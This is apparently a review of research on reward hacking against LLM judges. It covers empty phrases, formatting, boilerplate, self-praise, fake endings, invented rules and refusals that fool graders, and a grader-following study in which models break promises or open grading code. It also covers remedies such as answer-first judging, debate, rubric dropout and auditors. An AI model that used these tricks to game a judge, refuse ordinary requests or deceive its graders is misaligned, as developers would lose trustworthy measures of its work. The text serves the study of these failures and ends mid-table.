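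This evidence all comes from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The researchers looked for 14 known kinds of trick and would have missed new ones. In the main runs, planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and none of the three runs without it led to exploitation. In the two-trick runs, the share was 3% to 3.8%, and exposure still worked. Exposure appears to be a good way to rank tricks that a policy already writes, but these experiments provide little evidence about how often policies come up with such tricks themselves.

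### Does the judge accept the trick less as it spreads?

In CHERRL and in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the trick's raw payoff could not fall simply because the trick became more common. It could change only if the content of the answers changed. A policy might drift towards wordings that the judge scores lower, or it might find ones that the judge scores higher.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) tracked how many wrong answers fixed judges accepted during training. The study, again in mathematics, had 42 runs and 12 pairings of a policy with a judge. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. To make the judges comparable, Wang set each one's cut-off so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

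In all 12 pairings of policy and judge, the judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers as training went on. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 27% of wrong answers at the start and 86% between steps 101 and 150. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted 16% and 47% over the same periods. The policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25% under the 3-billion-parameter judge and stayed at 33% under the 7-billion-parameter judge. It fell to 2% under an even weaker judge.

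These policies wrote fluent solutions with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic, such as two correct additions followed by a wrong total, rather than empty phrases. There was no single trick whose share one could count. Acceptance may have risen because the policies found more persuasive ways to be wrong, or because they wrote more of the wrong answers that the judge had always accepted. In either case, the average reward for a wrong answer rose during training.

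Acceptance of wrong answers usually stopped rising at a level that depended on the judge. Within a family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters facing the same small policy, acceptance settled at about 47% for Qwen, 76% for Llama and 89% for OLMo. The runs lasted only 150 to 250 steps, so a plateau could mean either that the policy had run out of better wordings or that learning had slowed.

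Wang also trained both policies on a reward that checked the final answer directly. The larger policy's accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the judges caused its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the direct check, so its failure to improve under the judges is only weak evidence against them. Its decline under the worst of them is stronger evidence.

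### An accidental takeover

The researchers in the experiments above were looking for reward hacking, but *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that turned up during other work. Su trained four models on each of four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in total. In the question-answering part of the training, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference and marked it correct or incorrect.

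Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained only on question answering. Around step 400, its score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. GPT-4o also graded that test. The policy had started to write longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of invented background.

Su then examined a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. The judge marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words, slightly fewer than before training. Random variation in grading could not explain the difference, because the score stayed between 32% and 34% when Su had GPT-4o regrade the same answers five times.

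To isolate the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o restructure several policies' answers without changing the content, then graded them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The hacking policy gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA, the question set it had trained on. When another OpenAI model did the restructuring, the hacking policy lost 1 point on one question set and 5 on the other, while the comparison policies gained 12 to 17.

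In three of the four comparisons, the hacking policy had nothing to gain from more formatting, presumably because it already used the style that the judge preferred. Other policies could still have benefited from the same trick. But restructuring brought the untrained model to at most 20%, well short of 31.3%, so the hacking policy had probably learned something more specific than neat formatting, perhaps the invented background. Su does not report checking that the restructured answers kept their content, so some of the gains may have come from changes in content.

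Su does not explain the gap between the 95% on the training curve and the 31.3% in the final sample. The gap is far larger than the judge's random variation. HotpotQA shows a similar gap, with about 95% on the curve and 50.7% in the sample. The two measurements may have used different questions or settings, or the policy may have partly abandoned the style by the end. Headings, which are part of that style, appeared in 59% of answers in the final HotpotQA sample.

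If the policy kept the style but the judge accepted it less often, this would be the only fall in raw payoff in any of these runs. Checking this would take the style's share and its acceptance rate at both points, and Su reports neither for the peak. The judge also did not change during the run, which gives no reason to expect such a fall.

Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and saw no further hacking in many more runs. That is encouraging, but 15 of the 16 runs with the old instructions had also shown no hacking.

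### A trick in every answer at once

A system can learn to exploit a judge without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that improved AI agents by rewriting their instructions. A separate language model proposed changes to an agent's instructions, and the software kept a change if the agent's measured pass rate did not fall.

One of these agents reviewed contracts for compliance problems. An LLM judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers and weighted certain terms heavily. The optimizer found this pattern and added an instruction to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80%, but the agent became no better at identifying problems.

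After a single edit, the trick went from appearing in almost no answers to appearing in all of them. Even then it raised the pass rate by 57 percentage points, so universal use did not eliminate its raw payoff. The optimizer could also still detect that payoff because it compared whole sets of instructions. A version without the boilerplate would have scored far lower, and the software would have rejected it. GRPO would have compared answers that all contained the boilerplate, which would have shown no advantage from including it.

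The figures come from single runs on small sets of cases. Each compliance test had fewer than 20 cases, and no single total below 20 can produce both 23.1% and 80%, so the two percentages may not cover the same cases. The trick's payoff also wasn't measured when only some of the answers used it, so it can't be plotted against the share of answers that used it.

### Noticing the spread

Su noticed the takeover because a score rose implausibly fast, and confirmed it by searching for the reference answers. Open-ended tasks often have no reference answer, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that looks for hacking in the training record, using only the prompts, rubrics, answers and overall scores. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a suspicious feature, counts how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

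The agent detected hacking in all six CHERRL runs where it occurred, and it misjudged the onset by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which looked at each step's samples in isolation, missed three of the six even when it could see the scores. A single self-praising answer looks unremarkable, and a takeover shows in how the feature's share changes between steps. Each search cost about five cents. The researchers tested the agent only on runs that contained hacking, so its false alarm rate on healthy runs is unknown.

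## Tests of whether a trick that fools one judge fools others

A developer who finds that a policy has learned to fool its judge can replace the judge or add others. Whether that helps depends on how far the judges share the weakness. Suppose three judges each accept a trick half the time, and an answer earns a reward only if all three accept it. The trick succeeds 12.5% of the time if the judges' errors are independent, but 50% of the time, the same as with one judge, if they all make the same errors.

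The overlap in judges' weaknesses also determines how large a population of policies can benefit from the trick. Unconnected policies can all discover a weakness that judges share, and a competitor can exploit it without knowing which judge it will face. A trick that exploited a weakness unique to one judge would gain nothing with the others. The overlap therefore lets the trick spread more widely, but it doesn't make the payoff depend on the proportion of policies using it.

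### Empty answers

After empty phrases took over their training run, Zhao and colleagues tested how many other judges would accept such answers. They gave twelve judges ten empty answers: a blank, three punctuation marks, and six stock phrases that introduce a solution, in four languages. Each judge also saw the question and a reference solution, which was enough information to reject the answers. The table shows results for eight of the judges on five sets of questions.

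| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All the general-purpose models accepted some empty answers, but they were most vulnerable on different kinds of problems. On competition mathematics, Claude 4 accepted 28% of the empty answers and o1 only 0.4%. On grade-school problems, Claude 4 accepted 5% and o1 18%. A panel that required both models to accept an answer would therefore have rejected most of these.

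Asking the same judge several times is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5 reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts, the 72B model's average false-positive rate fell from 67% to 51%, but the 7B model's rose from 13% to 40%. Larger judges were not reliably safer either. Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had few false positives and agreed well with GPT-4o, while the 32B and 72B models accepted more empty answers.

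The last two judges in the table show that this weakness can be repaired. Both started as the 7B Qwen model. Fine-tuning on 160,000 graded answers produced Multi-sub RM. To produce Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from real solutions, labelled as wrong. None of the ten test answers was among these additions, so Master-RM's resistance extended to phrases it had not trained on. It also agreed with human graders about as often as Multi-sub RM did. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, no policy exploited the small judge xVerify, which also suggests that judges need not be susceptible to empty answers.

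A judge that resists known phrases may still be fooled by other strings. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched each judge's output probabilities for weak points and found tokens that pushed false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to an answer worked 27.5% to 58% of the time on Llama-based judges, but at most 23% on judges based on Qwen or Gemma. In another study they review, judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 78% of cases, while classifiers that only output a score resisted them.

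### Mistakes that judges have in common

Judges also make the same mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. On 51 pairs, all nine models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no such pairs.

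Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/*φ*, about 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

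People also disagreed about some of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' errors matched the answer a minority of people gave. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a test that involved choosing the better of two answers, which is closer to an LLM judge's usual work. Larger panels can still help against deliberate attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that attacks succeeded 39% of the time against three models, 27% against five and 19% against seven.

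*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) does not include the harder test of attacks from a policy trained against the whole panel.

### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, examined what happens when training rewards answers for looking right. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions, then judged them itself. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely, and Zhou ran this process twice. Zhou checked the answers against the correct solutions, a "hidden anchor" that neither the policy nor the judge ever saw. The policy had to answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

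On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The pass rate did not rise this way when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so the judge's rewards caused the increase. The policy's wrong answers became shorter and were neatly structured but contained arithmetic mistakes. It had not learned an empty phrase or a formatting trick.

Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

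| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers, but by different amounts. Gemma accepted about 65% of the share it had previously rejected, and Llama only 17%. Wang also tested a Llama judge on wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges during training. On the same scale, answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 7% and 36%, though some of those that had fooled the strongest were correct answers misread as wrong. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly transferred, scoring 5% for one policy and −18% for the other. Less convincing errors may be enough to fool a weak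 judge, and those errors would be less likely to fool other judges.

The three-judge panel failed partly because its members made the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. The actual figures were 44% and 55%, so shared mistakes accounted for only 8 percentage points after training. The bigger problem was that each judge accepted most of the wrong answers on its own. The 55% comes from the most favourable of three training runs, and the average across the three was 65%.

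Using the panel as the reward did not stop the policy from fooling judges. After training against the panel, the policy got 73% of its wrong answers past all three judges, up from 41%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85%, compared with 77% when the policy had trained against Qwen3-14B itself, although Zhou measured the 85% on a smaller set of questions. Training against several judges may therefore teach a policy errors that convince more judges. But Qwen3-14B is from the same family as one of the panel's members, so this is weaker evidence about unrelated judges.

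Zhou also gives a theoretical reason why voting fails. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, so is a panel under any ordinary voting rule, whether it requires one vote, a majority or unanimity. A policy that makes its errors look more plausible will therefore get more of them past the panel. The argument assumes that all the judges agree about what is plausible, but Llama's small increase suggests that they only partly agree.

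### Making the judge answer first

The amount by which a judge can overstate a policy's accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *F* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *N* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*F* − *aN*,

which can be at most 1 − *a*. With an accuracy of about 0.2, the limit is about 0.8, and the observed gap was 0.74. When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy was 0.84 before training, so the limit was 0.16, and the gap reached 0.09. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it follows from the fact that a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers. It tells developers where they have most to lose, not whether a policy will exploit the judge.

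A judge may be harder to fool if it solves each question without seeing the policy's answer and accepts only answers that match its own. It would then accept a wrong answer only when it had made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate could not exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the questions this way, which gives a limit of 7%.

When told to solve the problem itself before grading, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, far above the limit, so the answer in front of it must have influenced its own. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. This procedure changed both the order of the judge's work and the rule for acceptance, so the improvement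 may not come entirely from having the judge write its answer first.

The remedy also worked during training. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, none of about 380 wrong answers earned a reward. The policy did not become noticeably more accurate, but the judge's scores no longer showed a false improvement.

Having the judge commit to its own solution before judging works only if the judge can solve the task. In a programming test, Zhou let judges pick from 16 candidate programs per problem and measured how far the judges' pass rate exceeded the programs' success rate on hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that can be compared directly, which rules out most essays and advice.

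### A trick that also fooled the gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended tasks, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge. It graded about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those grades. Some of these smaller judges gave a grade immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's reasoning as well as its grades, reasoned in writing first.

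The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies against the smaller judges. Policies trained against judges that did not reason eventually earned nearly perfect grades from those judges, while the gold judge's grades collapsed. Making these judges larger only delayed this. When policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades also rose, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

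The researchers read the outputs of one of these policies, an 8B Llama model, and found that it was refusing ordinary requests. It justified each refusal with an invented rule, then added text that made the answer appear to have ended, followed by a favorable assessment of the refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 examples. The gold judge still gave such answers high grades after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the pattern.

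The trick transferred to the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%). The benchmark used a different judge, different prompts, and pairwise comparison instead of separate grades. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the result doesn't show that the trick would work equally well on another developer's judge.

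How closely a judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict whether the trick would transfer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the 4B reasoning judge scored 0.86. An 8B reasoning judge that had never seen the gold judge's reasoning also scored 0.86, and a 14B judge that did not reason but received rubrics from the gold judge scored 0.90. Policies learned to fool all three, but only those trained against the 4B judge also earned high grades from the gold judge. By learning to reason like the gold judge, the 4B judge may have picked up the gold judge's blind spots, which a policy could then discover without training against the gold judge.

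This is a serious problem for gold checks, because a developer who followed only the gold judge's grades would have concluded that the policy was improving and that a judge with more reasoning was safer. The grades also rose late, so shorter experiments, such as those by Lyu and colleagues and by Wang, could miss such a trick.

Having the judge answer first did not prevent a similar trick. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy against a pairwise reasoning judge. The policy wrote an actual answer, but surrounded it with praise and with invented requirements that its own answer met and its rival's did not. It scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mainly programming and mathematics, even though the instructions for those prompts tell GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging. In one published example, GPT-4.1 treated the invented requirements as the user's and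 wrote its own answer to fit them. Answering first offers little protection if the judge has already read the policy's output and that output can change what the judge thinks the question is. Zhou's version in which the judge never sees the policy's answer would prevent this.

### Do separate policies learn the same trick?

A weakness that judges share lets separate policies converge on one trick, but each policy still has to find the trick. Liu and colleagues trained three different base models against the same reasoning judges, and all three earned high grades from the gold judge. However, they document the refusal strategy only for Llama and report that the two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark. They attribute this to differences between the base models. That explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy exploits the weaknesses it already tends to trigger, even if the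 judge has others that would earn a higher reward.

The two Llama policies began as the same model and also ended up with different strategies. One refused to answer, while the other answered and rewrote the request. They had trained against different judges, one pointwise and one pairwise, and inventing requirements that a rival answer fails to meet helps only with a pairwise judge. Both policies still converged on two tactics, praising their own work and trying to make the judge misread where their output ended.

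Zhou provides better evidence that different base models can converge. In a repeat of the experiment, Gemma-3-12B wrote and judged its own answers in five runs, and its judge became more lenient towards its wrong answers in only three of them. Zhou showed answers from three of the five runs to Qwen3-4B, which had initially accepted 35% of the wrong ones. Qwen accepted 62% and 64% after two runs in which Gemma had learned to fool its own judge, and 31% after one in which it had not. Qwen and Gemma policies had therefore each learned, from their own judgments, to make errors that convinced the other's judge.

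The policies learned a general way of being convincingly wrong. Someone who measured the share of policies using any one wording might conclude that no trick had spread, even if most policies were exploiting the same weakness.

### Pleasing whichever judge is present

A policy that could work out what each judge rewards would not need a transferable trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment, in which researchers trained two copies of each model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that follows the grader should write in whichever style its documents say the grader prefers. The researchers also trained three other models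 to each favour a particular authority, and the method correctly identified which authority each was trying to please.

o3 increasingly followed its grader over a training run that included no safety training. This trend held on average across 14 coding tests, but the model's behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

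Learning one kind of cheating may strengthen this tendency. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests, changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. A policy that has learned a trick for one judge might therefore become more likely to look for a new trick when the judge changes.

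The documents described the grader's preferences, so the experiment measured the models' willingness to follow them more than their ability to discover them. Some versions of o3 did look for this information themselves, and in certain tests they searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts. But an LLM judge's weaknesses are not written in a file, so a policy would have to infer them from experience. The experiments also involved automated graders for code, and the attempt to find the same trend in Olmo 3 failed, so it remains uncertain how common this tendency is among policies trained against LLM judges.

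## Training experiments in which the judge or the rules change

A developer who discovers a trick can add a rule against it, retrain the judge, or help the judge spot it. The trick then earns less reward, so training pushes the policy towards something else. The problem ends if that is honest work, but if it is another trick, that trick spreads until someone notices it and the cycle repeats.

This loop can make a trick spread and then decline, as a mimic can when it becomes too common. But the trick's popularity matters only if it affects when the developer notices it or decides to act.

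### Patching speed and learning speed

In CHERRL's medical runs, favoured words spread from 20% of answers to 60% in 18 steps, so the ratio of answers with them to answers without them grew sixfold. The replicator equation predicts that this ratio grows by a constant factor at each step. If it does, a developer who notices the trick at 20% and changes the judge five steps later would find it in 29% of answers. After a delay of 50 steps, it would be in 97%.

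The delay matters because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group gets the same grade. When 97% of answers use the trick, about four in five groups of eight contain only such answers, all of which a patched judge would reject. At 29%, almost every group includes an answer without the trick. A late patch can therefore remove the payoff long before the policy stops using the trick. After an early patch, another trick can still take over if the policy has already learned one. This happened after a short delay when Lyu and colleagues blocked a winning trick from the start.

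*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a safeguard, tested in small simulated environments, that compared the policy before and after each update. It did not reliably prevent hacking because it could detect a hack only after the policy had changed. By then, the network that predicted the policy's reward had begun to favour the hack, and so had the reward model. The proposed alternative is to forecast where training is heading.

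*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) proposes revising the rubric when the grades within groups of answers to the same prompt stay saturated. This avoids needless revisions, but by the time all the answers in a group get the same grade, they may all contain the trick.

Updating the judge quickly can also fail if the update relies on old answers. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), an evaluator improved more when trained on the current policy's answers, while further training on the original policy's answers could make it worse.

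*Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model, a network that scores answers to mathematics problems, with one that developers kept updating. Around step 120 of training against the fixed model, the average reward jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy on test problems fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated model, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The updates prevented a collapse but hardly raised accuracy above the 58% first reached with the fixed model.

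### Revising the reward every five steps

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on writing and role-play. Every five training steps, a separate AI system looked for faults in recent grades and proposed several changes to the reward. It compared the old and new rewards on the same answers and adopted a change only if it fixed the fault without making useful grades worse.

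The changes could affect both the criteria and how the judge's findings became a score. For example, adding a criterion about evidence may only slightly lower the overall grade of an answer that contains invented statistics. A separate penalty can outweigh any points the answer gains by including them.

The researchers defined hacking patterns in advance, hid them from the system that revised the reward, and counted how often the patterns occurred.

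| Reward used in training | Hacking rate, writing | Hacking rate, role-play | Role-play quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 6.1% | 60.9 |
| Fixed general rubric | 13.8% | 7.4% | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 14.7% | 8.5% | 60.0 |
| Rubric that gains criteria during training | 11.0% | 9.6% | 59.6 |
| Rubric built from comparisons of answers | 10.1% | 8.8% | 58.6 |
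| EvoRS | 6.5% | 5.3% | 65.7 |

In the writing tasks, hacking increased during training under both the fixed and the adaptive rubrics. Under EvoRS it stayed lower, and it fell further after a revision of the reward. A responsive predator would cause this kind of decline, but the decline followed a change in the rules and may have had nothing to do with how common hacking was. Adapting the criteria alone was not enough in role-play, where the two methods that did only this ended with more hacking than the fixed rubrics.

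The researchers then used EvoRS's final set of rules from the first step of a new run. Role-play quality came to 60.6, slightly below the untrained model's. The final rules may have suited only the policy at the end of the original run. If so, applying every patch from one run at the start of the next may help less than a developer expects.

### Closing loopholes one at a time

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, followed the patching loop for much longer, using written regulations instead of a judge's rubric. They built 72 simulated environments. Thirty-two reproduce real rules, such as airline ticket contracts, without the amendments that later closed loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the other 20 retell the planted cases in fictional worlds.

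The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, reads the regulation, the scoring criteria and any patches so far, then writes six plans. Gemini 3 Flash works out which actions each plan involves and how many points they earn. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. After each round, the system turns every successful exploit into a new patch in plain language and adds it to the prompt, so the rules change while the scoring model stays the same.

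In ten rounds on the real regulations, the policy found 61% of the loopholes that later amendments had closed. A version that saw a growing list of patches but did not update its weights found 43%. The researchers then extended training to 100 rounds in five environments:

| Environment | Distinct loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
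| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

If the pass rate counts plans that broke no patch, the patches had removed most of the payoff by the end, though a single round is a small sample. The policy still found loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues report that many of the later, low-scoring plans used the same exploit in language that sounded more compliant. They attribute this to patches that banned the visible way of earning points but left the underlying gap in the rules open, in environments such as drug patents and credit cards.

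This is the best evidence that patching can make a trick subtler, but it comes from reading the plans, and the researchers do not report what share were disguised. The reward also included a bonus for beating the best score so far, which encouraged stronger exploits whether or not anyone patched the old ones. Making penalties 20 times as large delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the policy eventually found.

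In a separate test, the patch arena, a loophole's survival did depend on how common it was. The researchers pooled the strategies that several search methods had found. In each of five rounds, they closed the most common surviving loophole, and Gemini decided which strategies still worked. Strategies from reinforcement learning survived markedly longer than those from an evolutionary search, although each kind alone needed about the same number of patches. Many of the evolutionary strategies probably looked different but relied on the same few gaps.

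In the arena, common loopholes lost their payoff sooner because they were common, which is negative frequency dependence. But the researchers built this effect into the procedure, and the strategies could not change in response. The arena measures how well a set of exploits withstands a rule of patching the most common loopholes first. It does not show whether developers actually patch in that order.

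### Adding an opponent

Debate leaves the judge unchanged but gives it an argument against each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

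In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic, and the judge read the critic's objections before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used known solutions to measure accuracy, but not to calculate the reward in either version.

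The baseline policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, and by 60%, almost all did. Meanwhile, the reward kept rising and accuracy fell. Other tricks also contributed to the reward, so its rise does not measure the payoff of imitation alone. Still, there is no sign that the judge became harder to fool as imitation became nearly universal. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

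With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver did not develop the same hacking behaviours. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. More importantly for a developer who has no correct answers to check against, accuracy stayed near its peak, so it mattered less when training stopped.

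The critic had to learn alongside the solver, since debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline in preliminary experiments. When the researchers paired solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training, they found that the critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the solver for the first 40%. After that, neither clearly gained on the other. The researchers saw no clear cycling like that in Kane and Zollman's simplest begging game.

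Part of debate's advantage could come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to learn tricks by any given step. A second experiment is less open to this objection. In it, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. A critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more, although both versions were debates.

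The critic also learned to fool the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every prompt. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but the critic still used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solver. Telling it to be an honest broker made no difference, because it received more reward for attacking every solution.

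Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because only the solver's first answer matters after training. They worry more that a word limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They cite a similar experiment by another team in which solvers became more accurate but critics increasingly exploited the judge.

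Showing the judge a rival answer instead of a critique did not help it detect the trick. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the policy learned to hack it faster than it hacked the single-solution baseline. Seeing rival answers can still improve a judge's ranking of ordinary answers, as it did for translations.

### Hiding some of the criteria

A developer can also change the rules at random, without first discovering a trick. *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes criteria from the rubric at each training step, usually 30% or 50% of them, and grades all the answers to a prompt on the rest. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion is therefore not rewarded every time.

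The experiments trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions, as a gold check. The results for the largest model, with eight billion parameters, were:

| | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
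| Best gold score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria that only the training judge accepted, steps 400–600 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half of it. The difference persisted when the researchers extended training from about 1.3 passes through the training questions to two. However, each condition had only one run. The benefit also varied, and for the smallest model, dropping half the medical criteria left the average gold score unchanged.

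The decline may continue because of how the rewards are calculated. If each criterion counts half the time, the average reward for satisfying any of them falls by half, for honest work and tricks alike. GRPO then cancels this reduction by adjusting for the spread of the grades. This leaves only noise, which slows learning most when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. A trick that persuades the judge that an answer meets every criterion, such as a general assurance of compliance, would still work on whichever criteria remained.

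Redundant criteria cause a related problem. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout, dropping each independently with a probability of one half removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved gold scores further for every model size.

Giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differed most had the opposite effect. The average gold score on medical questions fell to 27.0%, below the score with the ordinary rubric. The policy may have been starting to learn how to exploit those criteria.

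### Training a detector

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for tricks before the main training began. They trained one language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being detected. A small classifier, the Auditor, learned to recognize the Hacker's tricks from the reward model's internal activity. Training alternated between the two.

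The researchers then froze the Auditor and trained an ordinary policy. They multiplied each reward by the square or cube of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer was genuine. With squaring, an answer with a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.2 would earn only 0.036. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The retrained reward model had learned from the Hacker's outputs before policy training began.

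| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
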